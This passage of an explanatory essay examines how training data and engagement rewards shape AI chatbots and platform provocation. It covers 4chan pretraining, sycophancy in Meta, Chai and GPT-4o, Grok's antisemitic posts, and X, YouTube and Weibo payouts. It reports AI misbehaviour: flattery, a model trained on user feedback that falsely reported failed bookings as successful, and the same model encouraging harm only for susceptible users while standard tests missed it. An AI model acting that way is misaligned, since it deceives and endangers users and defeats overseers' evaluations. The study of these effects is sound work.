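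Later training can reverse much of the toxicity a model learns from such text. For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained billion-parameter models on C4, a dataset of filtered web text, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 100, a model with no 4chan text scored 41.4, and one with 10% scored 49.5. The researchers then trained both models on pairs of better and worse answers. The score of the model without 4chan text fell only to 38.9, while the other model's fell to 27.5.

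The proposed explanation is that a model needs enough examples of hostility to represent it separately from other concepts. If it has seen very few, its internal representation of hostility overlaps with those of unrelated concepts, and training that suppresses hostility disturbs them too. The benefit shrank when 4chan supplied 20% of the text, with the score rising again to 29.3. Models fine-tuned only to imitate good answers, a simpler method, also gained much less from the 4chan text.

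Pretraining can still affect a model's behavior after fine-tuning. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems to a model's training text, making up about 1% of the total. After extensive fine-tuning, the model chose the harmful option in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 34% for a model without the additions. A model given accounts of badly behaved AI instead did worse at first, but after fine-tuning it did better than the model without additions, much as Li's 4chan models did. Fine-tuning removed most of the models' differences in psychopathy and similar traits on TRAIT. The added texts described how AI systems behave, so the results may not apply to text with an angry tone.

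Hostile text in fine-tuning is more likely to affect what users see, because there may be no later training to correct it. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to write replies that would calm toxic Reddit users. To help it fit in, they fine-tuned some versions on ordinary exchanges from five political communities. Adding these exchanges raised the share of toxic outputs from 0.8% to 13.3%, even though the researchers had not picked them for hostility.

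A toxicity classifier can miss some of the change in tone. *Incivility and Rigidity* (2024) reports on models fine-tuned on political posts from Twitter and Reddit. Across three settings with increasingly uncivil training text, the average score for respect in the models' writing fell from 0.52 to 0.35, and the score for compassion fell from 0.53 to 0.26. The toxicity score also fell, from 0.21 to 0.18.

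Training on coarse language alone may have wider effects. The blog post *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes fine-tuning models on answers full of swearing. The models began to misbehave in other ways, though differently from models trained to write insecure code. The AI judges used to evaluate the models were biased against swearing even when told to ignore tone, so they may have overstated the misbehavior.

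Fine-tuning itself may cause some of these changes. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) found that even harmless examples can undo a developer's work to reduce toxicity, in ways that are hard to predict. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and misaligned after five to ten steps of training on benign human writing. Cima's Reddit exchanges might therefore have raised toxicity partly by weakening the effects of the model's earlier training. If a content farm fine-tuned a model on its most successful posts and those posts were hostile, the content and the fine-tuning itself would both tend to make the model more toxic, and the operator would have little reason to correct either effect.

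## Does training chatbots on users' approval make them inflammatory or flattering?

A post on X can earn its author money from people who hate it. A chatbot's reply usually has only one reader, and companies that train on users' reactions mostly look for signs of approval, such as a heart or a thumbs-up. Meta, OpenAI and the companion app Chai have all reported that training on such signals made their chatbots friendlier, more agreeable or better at holding people's attention. None of them reports a chatbot that learned to insult people, but agreeing with an angry person can make them angrier.

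### Training on hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) trained versions of Meta's general chatbot, Meta AI, to earn heart reactions, which users leave on about 0.1% of replies. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using Meta AI in their second week. Thumbs-up reactions were also linked to continued use, but more weakly.

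Researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart from users. People seldom give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model sometimes gave correct refusals low scores. Filtering the data barely helped, and they relied on a separate safety reward to counter the bias. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three used weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. In a live test, each version answered at least a million user prompts.

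| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The smaller gain in hearts is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 19%. The interval for the larger gain is 19% to 37%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even though one person may send many.

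According to the paper's introduction, the models kept their helpfulness and safety, but both scores got worse. The score from the helpfulness reward model fell from 1.53 to 1.28. If the gap were the same on every prompt, the formula Meta used for pairs of advertisements would predict that people prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time. Safety violations rose slightly, and the rise did not grow with the weight on hearts.

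The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The models also learned to sign off with lines such as "bye, sending love!", because users often give a heart at the end of a conversation. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was typing gibberish. This over-optimization conflicts with a company's interest in engagement, since a goodbye gives people a reason to leave.

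Nothing in these results suggests hostility, but the researchers judged tone with a sentiment classifier and by reading examples, so they could have missed replies that warmly agreed with something the model should have questioned. Warmth and agreement may go together. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) cites a Nature paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher whose title says that training models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

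### Companions that keep people talking

Companies can use hearts to see which replies users like, but the maker of a companion app may care more about whether users keep talking. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai used that signal. For each message, its chatbot wrote several possible replies, usually four, and a reward model chose the one to send. The chatbot did not learn from these choices, so the method resembles a content farm picking the best of several posts.

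Chai increased average conversation length by up to 70% in this way. In a thirty-day test, it compared reward models that predicted different things and measured retention, the share of new users still using the app on day 30.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
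| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Choosing replies only by whether people were predicted to keep talking lengthened conversations the most but improved retention the least. One possible reason is that an annoyed answer counts as continuing the conversation, while a request for a different reply usually means the user was dissatisfied. Irvine and colleagues did not report how the chosen replies differed in tone, so the extra conversation may have come from better stories, flattery or arguments. Their paper also seems to be an unfinished draft, with an X in place of some numbers.

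Meta has since published a fuller account of engagement training for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, report that seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement in week-long tests with randomly chosen users. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in the amount of use per person who used them.

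The main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Nie and colleagues considered rewarding the model directly for predicted thumbs-up but decided this was unsafe. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so the reward would favour flattery. They used the predictions only to help choose training examples.

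Over 15 versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. The one version that failed to raise engagement used more emojis, and a reward model had rated it unusually highly. So Meta's characters seem to have become more engaging by becoming more pleasant. But the researchers' main measures did not include flattery, and a less preachy character may also object less often when it should.

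### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. ChatGPT described even a user's joke proposal for a cafe serving soggy cereal as having "potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation.

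OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its account does not compare models trained with and without the new reward.

Engagement also influenced which version of the update OpenAI released. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions and tried the most promising ones on some users. Four employees said users preferred the replies of a version known as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH felt off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy that might have settled the disagreement.

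Thumbs-up ratings therefore influenced the training, and return visits helped decide which trained model reached the public. Even without the new reward, using return visits to choose among many versions would favour flattery if people return more often to a chatbot that flatters them.

The new reward probably doesn't explain all of the sycophancy. OpenAI replaced HH with the March version, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. The March version may also have learned from users' reactions. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the problem, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of how it taught its models, and said that this time it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

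Users also disagreed about what they wanted. People in the tests liked HH, but after the release ChatGPT's most vocal users complained about the flattery. When OpenAI released the less flattering GPT-5 that August, others complained that it was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new version was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo included a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

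### Manipulating the users who reward it

OpenAI withdrew its update after a few days, so it is unclear what further training on thumbs-up would have done. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explored this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by repeatedly training Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from users simulated by other AI models.

The model quickly learned to do whatever pleased users. When a booking failed, it told them the booking had succeeded. It encouraged people who wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and it agreed strongly with users' political views, however extreme. The change in its political answers was smaller than the others because it had tended to agree with users about politics before the training. Models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also behaved worse after the training.

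In the experiment on therapy-like conversations, the researchers then made only 2% of users susceptible, meaning that they rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else sensible advice. As an invented example, suppose most users give sensible advice +1 and harmful encouragement −1, while susceptible users do the reverse. The model then gets the highest total score by encouraging only the susceptible users.

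- Sensible advice for everyone earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96.
- Encouragement for everyone earns −0.96.
- Encouragement for the susceptible 2% and sensible advice for the rest earns 1.

Singling out susceptible users adds only 0.04, but nothing in the reward discourages it. The model could identify these users from descriptions of their character, and still learned to do so when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

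Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy barely detected the change. Scores often stayed about the same even when every simulated user was susceptible, and the differences disappeared when 2% were. Toxicity classifiers look for rude language, so they can miss polite encouragement to steal.

Williams and colleagues decided which replies their simulated users would reward, so the study shows what training on such feedback can do, not how common the feedback is. They argue that at least a small minority of real people could plausibly give such feedback. They acknowledge that some of the setups were unrealistic, particularly one in which users who took harmful advice always had a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards.

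### One judge or many

No study seems to have trained the same model once on private approval and once on public engagement, so the likely difference has to be inferred from who reacts and which reactions count.

Suppose half of a chatbot's readers support party A and half support party B. The chatbot can write either a balanced message or an attack on B. If it writes the balanced message, 20% of readers approve and nobody argues. If it writes the attack, 30% of A's supporters approve, while none of B's supporters approve and 25% of them reply angrily. The table gives the average reward per reader for these invented numbers.

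| What the reward counts | Balanced message | Attack on B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in a private chat with a supporter of A | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Approval in a private chat with a supporter of B | 0.20 | 0 |
| Likes on a public post | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Likes and replies on a public post | 0.20 | 0.275 |

In private chats, the model does best by attacking B when it talks to A's supporters. By the same reasoning, it should attack A when it talks to B's supporters, so it learns to take each user's side. A public post has to be the same for everyone. The balanced message scores higher if only likes count, but the attack on B scores higher if replies count too, because replies from B's supporters then add to its score.

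Which message gets more likes depends on the audience. On a page where more than two thirds of readers support A, the attack gets more likes than the balanced message. A model trained on likes from such a page would learn to flatter its readers by attacking their opponents.

This suggests that training on approval in private chats should mainly produce warmth and agreement, while training on public engagement should produce more provocation, especially where replies count heavily. Some of the evidence fits. Meta's models became warmer when heart reactions counted in training, and Epstein and colleagues found that people on X liked posts that matched their values but often replied to posts that didn't. Training on Reddit scores, which fall when readers downvote a comment, mostly made models less toxic with ordinary prompts.

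But a private chat does not always reward agreement. If the signal is conversation length, as in one of Chai's tests, an angry reply from the user counts as much as a friendly one, so a chatbot might learn to start arguments. Using return visits as the signal may discourage this, because people can stop using a chatbot they find unpleasant. People have other reasons to stay on an unpleasant social network, such as friends and news, which a chatbot may not offer.

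### Grok in July 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok answers people publicly on X, so its replies have an audience as well as the user who asked. On July 8, 2025, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". PolitiFact quotes a post in which it said that people with surnames like "Steinberg" often turned up in extreme leftist activism.

According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed the behavior on "deprecated code" that made Grok susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the company as saying the faulty update was independent of the underlying language model and had been active for 16 hours.

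Willison (2025) reproduced the Grok account's explanation of which instructions had caused the trouble. The chatbot was told to be blunt and not worry about offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". The account said these instructions had led Grok to express unethical or controversial opinions to engage the user, and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in the thread, including hate speech.

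The episode fits the idea that trying to be engaging in public can make a chatbot inflammatory. However, it is weak evidence about training, because xAI blamed written instructions rather than a reward for views or replies. The instructions also invited Grok to offend people, so it is unclear how much "keep it engaging" contributed. Nobody outside xAI could fully check the explanation, and the company had some reason to blame old code rather than its model. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had changed Grok's instructions the day before, but it is unclear whether this was the same update.

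Training may still have mattered. Alex Mahadevan, an AI expert at the Poynter Institute, told PolitiFact that Grok had learned partly from posts on X, which can be full of misinformation and conspiracy theories. Some of what Grok said after its instructions changed may have come from those posts, even though the underlying model stayed the same.

xAI's explanation also blurs the line between flattery and provocation. Grok partly became hateful by going along with hateful users. In a private chat, the same behaviour would have looked like extreme agreement with one person, but on X everyone else could read it.

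### When agreement feeds anger

OpenAI listed "fueling anger" and urging impulsive actions among the effects of its GPT-4o update. A polite reply can be inflammatory if it makes someone angrier at their sister or boss, even though no toxicity classifier would flag it.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for ones that could distort people's beliefs, values or actions. In some, Claude confirmed users' elaborate stories of persecution, with emphatic replies such as "CONFIRMED". In others, it called someone the user knew "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, usually after hearing only one side. It also wrote complete personal messages that users appeared to send unchanged. Anthropic gives a confrontational message as an example of one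 a user might later regret.

Severe cases were rare, and not all of them involved anger. The most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm because they could not see what people did afterwards, though some users came back to say they regretted sending a message the chatbot had written.

Among the conversations they rated, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion. A company that trained on those ratings alone would therefore tend to encourage such replies. The comparison does not show that distortion caused the higher ratings, because people who discuss their relationships may be more generous with ratings than people who want help with a spreadsheet. But Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless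 answers, and it too sometimes preferred the more distorting reply.

Experiments provide some evidence that a chatbot's agreement affects how users treat other people. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) reports that, in work by Cheng and co-authors, an AI that fully affirmed users' opinions made them less willing to repair relationships, more inclined to justify themselves and more trusting of the AI. If two friends quarrel and each asks a flattering chatbot who was right, both may come away more certain and less ready to apologise, which can worsen the quarrel even if neither chatbot says anything rude.

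A flattering reply reaches far fewer people than an inflammatory post, though it can concern someone the reader sees every day. It is also harder for others to challenge, because nobody else sees it. But the tendency to flatter can change. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7, which it trained on data about relationship guidance, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when people asked for such guidance.

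## Can a better signal or payout rule stop rewarding provocation?

In January 2026, X stopped counting replies towards creators' pay and announced that it would pay only for views by Premium subscribers in the Home feed. According to PPC Land (2026), Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, blamed about half of all reply spam on people who used Telegram groups to game the payouts. Under the new rule, members of such groups earned nothing directly by replying to one another.

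An angry reply could still earn money for the person it was aimed at. X's ranking algorithm used predicted replies to choose posts for the Home feed, so a post that started an argument could reach more subscribers, and X would pay for those views. In April, Social Media Today still wrote that any interaction, from a comment to a like, would raise a creator's payout. Reply spam also persisted. In March, Tech-ish (2026) reported that Bier had shared figures on a growing problem with replies, and it blamed revenue sharing. Some of the spammers may not have been earning yet, since replying under popular posts also helps them gain the followers that X requires. Creators who had long discussions with a small audience lost the most from the change.

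On March 3, X began suspending creators' pay for 90 days for posting AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing the use of AI. A second offence ends their payments permanently. The rule penalizes deception, so it doesn't cover a labelled AI video of a burning city or real footage with a hateful caption. It may also encourage creators to post AI pictures instead. TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem* (2026) noted that X was cutting pay instead of removing posts, so viewers could still see the fakes.

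X also planned to give more weight to views from a creator's own region. Bier wanted to remove the incentive to post about other countries' politics, but Elon Musk stopped the plan after some of his favourite users complained, according to Social Media Today. Techpoint Africa dates the pause to March 25. Engadget later reported in *X is replacing revenue sharing with a new original content rewards program* that the change had taken effect, so it is unclear whether X ever used the new weights.

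Such a rule on Facebook would have reduced the earnings of the Sri Lankan network that posted about migration to Britain. It would make little difference to someone like Lefkowitz, who provokes people in his own country. Honest creators in places with few subscribers would lose more than those in places with many. Suppose foreign views count for a quarter as much as local ones, and a Nigerian creator gets 10 million verified impressions, 80% of them from abroad. At $8.50 per million, the payout falls from $85 to $34. An American with the same total but only 20% from abroad would still get about $72. This would give creators a reason to lie about where they live.

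In April, X cut payments to aggregators, accounts that mostly repost other people's material. Social Media Today quotes Bier as saying that their payouts had been "reduced to 60%" and would fall by another 20% in the next two weeks. Other reports said the first cut was by 60%. After that cut, an aggregator that had been earning $1,000 would get $600 by Bier's quoted wording and $400 by the other reports.

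Bier also announced a permanent pay deduction for people who put "BREAKING" on every post. They can avoid this rule by choosing another word. A broader rule against clickbait is harder to avoid but also harder to apply fairly, and creators lose money if X makes a mistake. TechRepublic pointed out that X had not publicly defined clickbait, explained how to appeal, or said whether it would cut pay for single posts or for whole accounts.

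X started giving part of the money to the people whose work aggregators had copied. TechStory reported that X later began crediting a copied post's impressions to the original author. This is fairer, but it could make original rage bait more profitable. If an inflammatory post gets 10 million views and copies of it get another 10 million, its author could now earn from all 20 million. But aggregators would have less reason to spread it.

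### What Original Content Rewards pays for

X closed revenue sharing on September 7, 2026. It had called the old programme "misaligned", and Roytburg took the replacement as an admission that the way X paid creators had shaped what they posted. Bier had stepped down two days before X announced the new scheme.

X's *Original Content Rewards Program* sets out the new rules. X pays for "qualified impressions", and each must meet four conditions:

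- The viewer subscribes to X Premium.
- The post appears in the viewer's Home feed, with at least half of it visible.
- X has not already counted that viewer for the same post.
- The view is not paid for, artificial or fraudulent.

To apply, a creator needs 500 verified followers and 500,000 Home feed impressions from verified users in the past 90 days. X reviews each application and can turn down people who meet the requirements.

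Counting each viewer once could reduce the reward for quarrels. Suppose 100,000 subscribers see a calm post once each, while 80,000 see an argument twice on average. The argument would earn 60% more than the calm post if X counted every view, but it earns 20% less if X counts each viewer once. PPC Land noted in January that X had not said how it treated repeat views under the old programme, so it is unclear how much counting each viewer once changes payouts. A provocative post still earns more if the ranking algorithm shows it to more people.

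The rules define original content as something the creator personally made, including commentary on other people's posts. Provocative creators often write their own material, which fits this definition. X approved Lefkowitz on the first day, and he told Roytburg that X had never contacted him about breaking a rule. His approval shows that a history of provocation doesn't keep someone out, though X could still refuse to pay for particular posts. X excludes posts from payment if they contain disinformation or have a helpful Community Note, so the dating story he made up about a stranger should earn nothing if X finds out it was false. His post about the cancelled date would be harder to exclude on those grounds.

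The originality rule may even favour strong opinions. According to Engadget, adding meaningful commentary to someone else's video makes it original, but merely describing it in a caption doesn't. Someone who reposts a protest clip with the date and place would earn nothing, while someone who adds an angry argument about the protesters might qualify. This disadvantages people who collect or translate useful material without giving their own views.

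Some of the other exclusions could limit provocation, depending on how X applies them. X won't pay for "potentially harmful" posts or pay creators who produce abusive content, but the rules don't mention posts that are merely meant to annoy. When Mercante asked what content the new programme was meant to discourage, X would not say. Written limits achieve little without enforcement, as ISD concluded about Meta's restriction on inflammatory immigration content.

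X also refuses to pay for posts created or published "using automated means". Taken literally, that rule would exclude much of what AI content farms produce. But X's rules keep the 90-day suspension for unlabelled AI war videos, which suggests that labelled ones can still earn money. X doesn't explain how much a person must contribute to an AI-made post for it to qualify.

No study seems to have measured whether X has become less inflammatory since September. Mustafa Aijaz, a vice president at the media company SoaR, told Mercante in August that agencies would have a stronger case for spending on X if the feed looked different within a quarter or two. Advertisers' spending may therefore eventually provide some indirect evidence.

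X has since tried a payment that doesn't depend on views. *X launches new bonus program for video creators* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes an invitation-only bonus for people who post 15 original vertical videos, each shorter than three minutes, on 15 different days within about a month. An enraging video counts the same as a dull one, so provocation doesn't increase the bonus. However, creators can earn it with filler, and X has to pay even if nobody watches. The scheme also gives its members faster entry to Original Content Rewards, where views again affect pay.

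### YouTube's rules on sameness and size

YouTube's rule against "inauthentic" videos targets mass production, so one carefully made rant would not break it. YouTube still allows AI-generated videos, but creators have to follow its rules to get paid (McClure, 2026, *YouTube explains its AI slop policy*). A content farm could respond by using AI to vary its videos at little cost. The rule could also hurt people who make harmless videos in a fixed format, such as daily weather reports.

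YouTube will also require larger audiences from February 1, 2027. PPC Land (2026) reports that new creators will need either 8,000 hours of watch time in a year (up from 4,000) or 20 million Shorts views in 90 days (up from 10 million). They will still need 1,000 subscribers. Existing members can stay in the programme, but they too must have 10 million Shorts views over the previous 90 days to receive money from the Shorts pool.

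YouTube's vice president of creator product, Amjad Hanif, said that some people with a few thousand views had been earning a few cents a month. Hanif expects YouTube to pay creators more in total in 2027 than in 2026. If so, larger channels will probably get more of the money. Smaller farms may find Shorts less profitable, especially if they spread their output over many channels. But small, harmless creators will lose income too and may post less. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues found that small channels posted less after YouTube stopped paying them in 2018.

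A minimum audience requirement can also encourage people to take risks. The table compares a safe and a risky strategy, both invented, for a channel that needs 10 million Shorts views in 90 days. In each row, both strategies average the same number of views, but the risky one does badly half the time.

| Channel | Safe strategy: views | Risky strategy: views | Average paid views, safe | Average paid views, risky |
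|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the minimum | 8 million | 4 or 12 million | 0 | 6 million |
| Above the minimum | 12 million | 8 or 16 million | 12 million | 8 million |

If provocative videos have less predictable audiences, the minimum gives a channel just below it a reason to try them and a channel safely above it a reason to avoid them. Which effect is larger depends on how many channels are near the minimum, a number YouTube doesn't publish.

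### Changing the feed instead of the payout

Platforms that pay by views can show provocative posts to fewer people, which reduces the reward for provocation without changing the payout formula. William Brady, who led the earlier research on likes and moral outrage, tested a feed that does this on the social network Bluesky. Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds, so the researchers didn't have to guess how a company's algorithm worked.

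Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who used Bluesky to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest posts first. The third, called "diversified extremity", lowered the ranking of people who posted unusually often, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely. The team analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week.

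Compared with the newest-first feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. This result is consistent with Milli's audit of Twitter, but in this study the researchers controlled the algorithm. The diversified feed showed people less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed, though the university's account doesn't include the size of the difference. Some reduction was almost inevitable because the researchers designed that feed to show fewer toxic posts.

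After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed did. They also judged more accurately how appropriate other users thought it was to post toxic content. This is encouraging for platforms, though enjoyment isn't the same as time spent or ads seen. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts completely, people spent less time and saw fewer ads on Facebook.

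The feeds made no significant difference to what participants posted, liked or shared. Nobody paid them for engagement, and two months may be too short for habits to change. Bluesky's users also lean left. Because the diversified feed changed several things at once, the results don't show whether limiting frequent posters would work without a penalty for toxicity.

People who depend on views would presumably try to get around such a feed. They could split their posts among several accounts to avoid the limit on frequent posting, or express the same contempt in polite language that a toxicity classifier would miss. The limit would also cost harmless people who post a lot, such as someone covering a flood hour by hour, part of their audience. Ranking by stated preference could still reward provocation, because many people want to see attacks on their opponents.

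### Paying people to correct posts

Platforms can pay users for corrections rather than attention. Since May 2025, the Chinese social network Weibo has offered 5 to 50 yuan (roughly $0.70 to $7) for approved notes that correct or add context to other people's posts. It pays only for the first approved note on a post, and for no more than three notes per account each day. If a post is misleading, Weibo can also give the note's author advertising revenue from it.

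*When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared the 90 days before and after payments began, using the earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without payments. An AI model rated the notes from 1 to 5 for relevance, evidence, objectivity, helpfulness and fluency, and the researchers averaged the five ratings. The ranges in the table are 90% credible intervals.

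| Daily average | Before | Expected after | Observed after | Difference from expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active contributors | 12.4 | 22.1 | 37.7 | +71% (35% to 118%) |
| Notes written | 17.0 | 32.0 | 76.6 | +140% (85% to 220%) |
| Quality of notes | 3.27 | 3.52 | 3.52 | 0.00 (−0.24 to +0.24) |
| Notes on display | 2.3 | 6.6 | 5.5 | −17% (−38% to +19%) |

The payments seem to have brought in many more notes without lowering their average quality, but there was no unpaid comparison group, so another change on Weibo at the time could have contributed. The increase in contributors faded over the 90 days. The extra notes may not have reached many readers, since only about 7% of notes written after payments began were on display when the researchers checked, compared with 14% of those written before.

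Unlike X, Weibo decides whether a note is good enough before paying for it. Lin and colleagues found almost no relationship between a note's quality and the likes, comments and reposts it received (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 is a perfect match). If Weibo had paid by engagement, good notes would have earned little more than bad ones.

Paying only for the first approved note gives people a reason to rush and to choose claims that are easy to check. Users complained about low-effort and copied notes, and some said others used notes to attack opposing camps. One contributor said that annotating a post took at least three to five times as long as writing an ordinary one. Others found Weibo's decisions hard to predict, and one compared submitting a note to buying a lottery ticket.

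The work can also attract the hostility that a platform might hope to reduce. Contributors face much of this abuse, while Weibo covers the cost of payments and reviews. One contributor reported thousands of abusive comments after a note became visible. On average, 9% of comments were toxic on the notes with the least engagement, compared with 63% on those with the most.

Notes can reduce the profit from false posts, such as one with a made-up statistic about migrants, particularly when the platform takes away the author's advertising money. They do less about provocation that contains nothing false. For example, a post that asks whether single women are too fussy gives readers nothing to correct.

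### Engagement in a chatbot's reward

Chatbot developers have more freedom than social platforms because they can choose which reactions to include in a model's reward and how much each counts. A developer might leave out user reactions and rely on trained raters and tests of accuracy and safety. Training then doesn't directly reward the model for winning positive reactions or keeping people talking. The model may still learn to flatter if the raters prefer agreement, or to write long, confident answers if those impress them. Raters may also fail to notice when an answer is correct but useless to the person who asked.

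Another option is to give approval a small weight:

reward = quality + *w* × approval

Quality here is a combined score for accuracy, safety and helpfulness. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.80 for quality and 0.30 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.75 and 0.90. The flattering answer gets the higher reward once the approval weight *w* is above 0.05 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.083. Raising *w* from 0.05 to 0.10 moves the honest answer's reward from 0.815 to 0.83 and the flattering answer's from 0.795 to 0.84.

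That calculation assumes the quality score can detect the flattery. If it rates both answers at 0.80, any weight above zero favours the flattering one. A low weight is safe only if other parts of the reward can detect what the developer wants to avoid. Even a small weight can teach a model odd habits, such as the extra goodbyes from Meta's chatbot. Developers could reduce the risk by first rejecting answers that fail tests for accuracy and sycophancy, then counting approval only among those that remain, though a model could still exploit whatever the tests miss.

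Developers can also use reactions only to find problems, not to train the chatbot. If thumbs-down ratings rise after an update, or people suddenly give far more hearts to advice about family quarrels, staff can read a sample of those conversations to find out why. This takes time and raises privacy questions, since staff have to read what users wrote. Training also loses signals that could have made the chatbot more pleasant to use.

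A developer that means to use engagement only as a warning can easily end up rewarding it, because engagement can also influence which version of a model the company releases, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-4o update. The developer would also have to avoid choosing a version because it raises engagement, which may be difficult when the company needs more users.

### What AI companies have published

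Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, says Claude should not flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about us is. Applying this rule still requires judgment, because someone who returns every day may be getting real help or becoming too dependent.

OpenAI's Model Spec says the company's models should avoid sycophancy and should not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. In August 2025, the company said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. It said it also looked at whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. Return visits are probably a better sign of usefulness than long conversations, but people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters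 them.

These documents mainly describe intended behaviour, and outsiders can test some of it. For example, they can describe the same quarrel to a chatbot from each person's side, in separate conversations, and see whether it agrees with both. They can repeat the test after each update and in long conversations, where a model may behave differently. But they can't normally see how a company weighted the reward, which versions it rejected or what numbers it used to choose between them. A chatbot that passes may therefore come from a company that never rewards engagement, or from one that does but has trained against this kind of flattery.
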